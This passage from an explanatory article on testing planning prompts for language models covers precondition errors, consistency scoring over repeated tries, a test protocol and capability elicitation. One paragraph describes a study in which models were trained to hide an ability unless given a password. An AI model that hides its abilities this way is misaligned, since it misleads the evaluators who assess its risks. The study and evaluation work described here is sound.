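The most elaborate methods, Tree of Thoughts and the critic agent, solved fewer tasks than direct prompting while using about 22 and 30 times as many tokens. The two methods at the top of the table use few tokens and look better, but none of the improvements for individual models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Step-Back, the method closest to listing preconditions, gained less than four points on average. The task descriptions already stated what every action requires, so a list of preconditions could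 only repeat them.

Ignored preconditions caused most of the failures. Depending on the prompt, 46–64% of the written plans for possible tasks contained an action that could not be carried out at that point, and these plans made up 89% of those that failed.

The agents did worse even though they could ask for the current state at any time and were free to read the whole task and write a full plan before acting. They checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with a forbidden action. The lack of checking can't fully explain the result, because a model that writes its plan in one go can't check the state either. The paper suggests that the agents commit to individual actions before they have a complete plan.

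On the impossible tasks, the models made the opposite error from those in CORE-100, which were too cautious. They recognised an impossible task in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%) and wrongly called a possible one impossible once in 1,440. If "this can't be done" is the cautious answer, *p*_A is 0.089, *p*_R is 0.001 and selectivity is about 0.09. A prompt that made these models somewhat more willing to give up could help them a lot.

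All four models (two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0) are old and were not trained to reason at length. The experimenters chose them because most of these methods date from before reasoning models. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a current model needs any of the methods.

### Repeated tries and small changes of wording

A prompt that works once may fail when you run it again or reword the request. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both problems on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

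They asked each model every question six times. If it was right *c* times, the probability that four tries picked at random from the six are all right is

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This is 1 for six right answers, 5/15 ≈ 33% for five and 1/15 ≈ 7% for four. Multiplying the values for the four questions in a family gives the probability that all 16 tries are right.

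Suppose a model answers three questions in a family correctly on all six tries and the fourth correctly on five. Its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its score for the family is only 33%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

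Much of this drop comes from the scoring rule, since one wrong answer in 16 tries fails a family. The questions are also a biased sample, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. Human raters, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how consistent they would be over 16 tries.

About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three variants combined. Asking one version of a question a hundred times, as Jo did with the car wash, would not show how much the errors depend on the variant.

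Differences in reasoning effort can be mistaken for the effect of a prompt. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high, its family score rose from 63.1% to 80.5% with no change to the questions. The score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. For Gemini 4 Neon, the effort setting made almost no difference.

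A few of the errors look like knowing-doing gaps. In 42 of the 132 cases where a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, it worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Nearly all of the 132 cases came from small models.

### A protocol for a planning prompt

The following procedure combines these lessons to test whether a prompt makes a model use more of its knowledge when it plans.

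1. Write each task in two versions that differ in one fact. A recipe might use ordinary pasta in one version and, in the other, noodles that the request says soften in cold water. A good plan boils water only for the first. Have several people confirm the right plan for each version, and add some impossible tasks.
2. Ask the model about the deciding fact in a separate conversation.
3. Develop the prompt on one set of tasks and test it on another. Otherwise the prompt may fit the quirks of the tasks that shaped it.
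4. Compare the prompt with no prompt and with neutral text of the same length. Keep the model version, reasoning effort and output limit the same.
5. Let the model write its plan last.
6. Run every task several times and in several wordings.
7. Check the plans with a validator where possible. If a judge has to mark them, give it the correct answer for that version only, and don't tell it which prompt produced the plan.
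8. Report *p*_A, *p*_R, the change in selectivity and the number of tokens. Name the main comparison in advance and correct for any others.
9. Read a sample of the failures. Some will be formatting errors or cut-off answers, which show nothing about planning.

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on the last of these steps. Its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes early results from examining the thousands of transcripts that the institute's tests of agents produce.

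One hundred pairs are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. In the CORE-100 trial, the 95% intervals for a change in selectivity ranged from ±0.03 to ±0.07. Four times as many pairs would roughly halve their width. The tasks also have to be hard enough for the model to fail some of them. METR, which measures what AI models can do, describes a similar problem in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It had relied mostly on tasks that take people eight hours or less, and these were becoming too easy for the models.

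The two rates then suggest what the prompt did:

| *p*_A | *p*_R | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays the same | The model responds more to the constraint. If it already knew the deciding facts, the gap has narrowed. |
| Rises | Rises as much | The model has become more cautious in general. |
| Stays the same | Falls | The model applies fewer constraints that don't exist. |
| Falls | Falls as much | The model has become less cautious in general. |
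| Stays the same | Stays the same | This prompt has no visible effect on these tasks. |

### What a failure under one prompt shows

The last row is the easiest to overinterpret. If a model keeps writing bad plans with a prompt meant to help, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but need a different prompt. A short run of failures may also be bad luck. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will fail all of its first 20 attempts about 12% of the time.

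Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities face the same difficulty, and they call drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that many methods, from careful prompts to external tools, can improve a model's performance after training, and that good elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating what a model can do.

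*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested methods for drawing out hidden abilities on models known to have one. The researchers trained the models to use the ability only when given a password, then tried to draw it out without the password. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, worked best. Someone who tried only an ordinary prompt could have concluded that these models lacked the ability.

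Fine-tuning is imperfect evidence of a knowing-doing gap because the training examples may teach the model the facts it was supposed to know already. To show that the model had the knowledge beforehand, an evaluator should keep the deciding facts out of the examples or test the model on facts the examples don't cover.

A success is usually stronger evidence than a failure. If a model writes selective plans with a prompt that contains none of the deciding facts, it must have been able to supply and use those facts.

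The right amount of elicitation depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone choosing a model for a kitchen robot needs to know how the model plans with the prompt the robot will use. A better result with another prompt helps only if the robot can use that prompt too. To assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack, an evaluator needs to know the best result a determined user could get.

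In either case, the conclusion should name the prompt and the test conditions. In the CORE-100 trial, one instruction to list conditions did not make the July 2026 version of GPT-5.4 more selective when it had to put its answer first. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is unable to use those conditions, and the HOB results suggest that it sometimes can.
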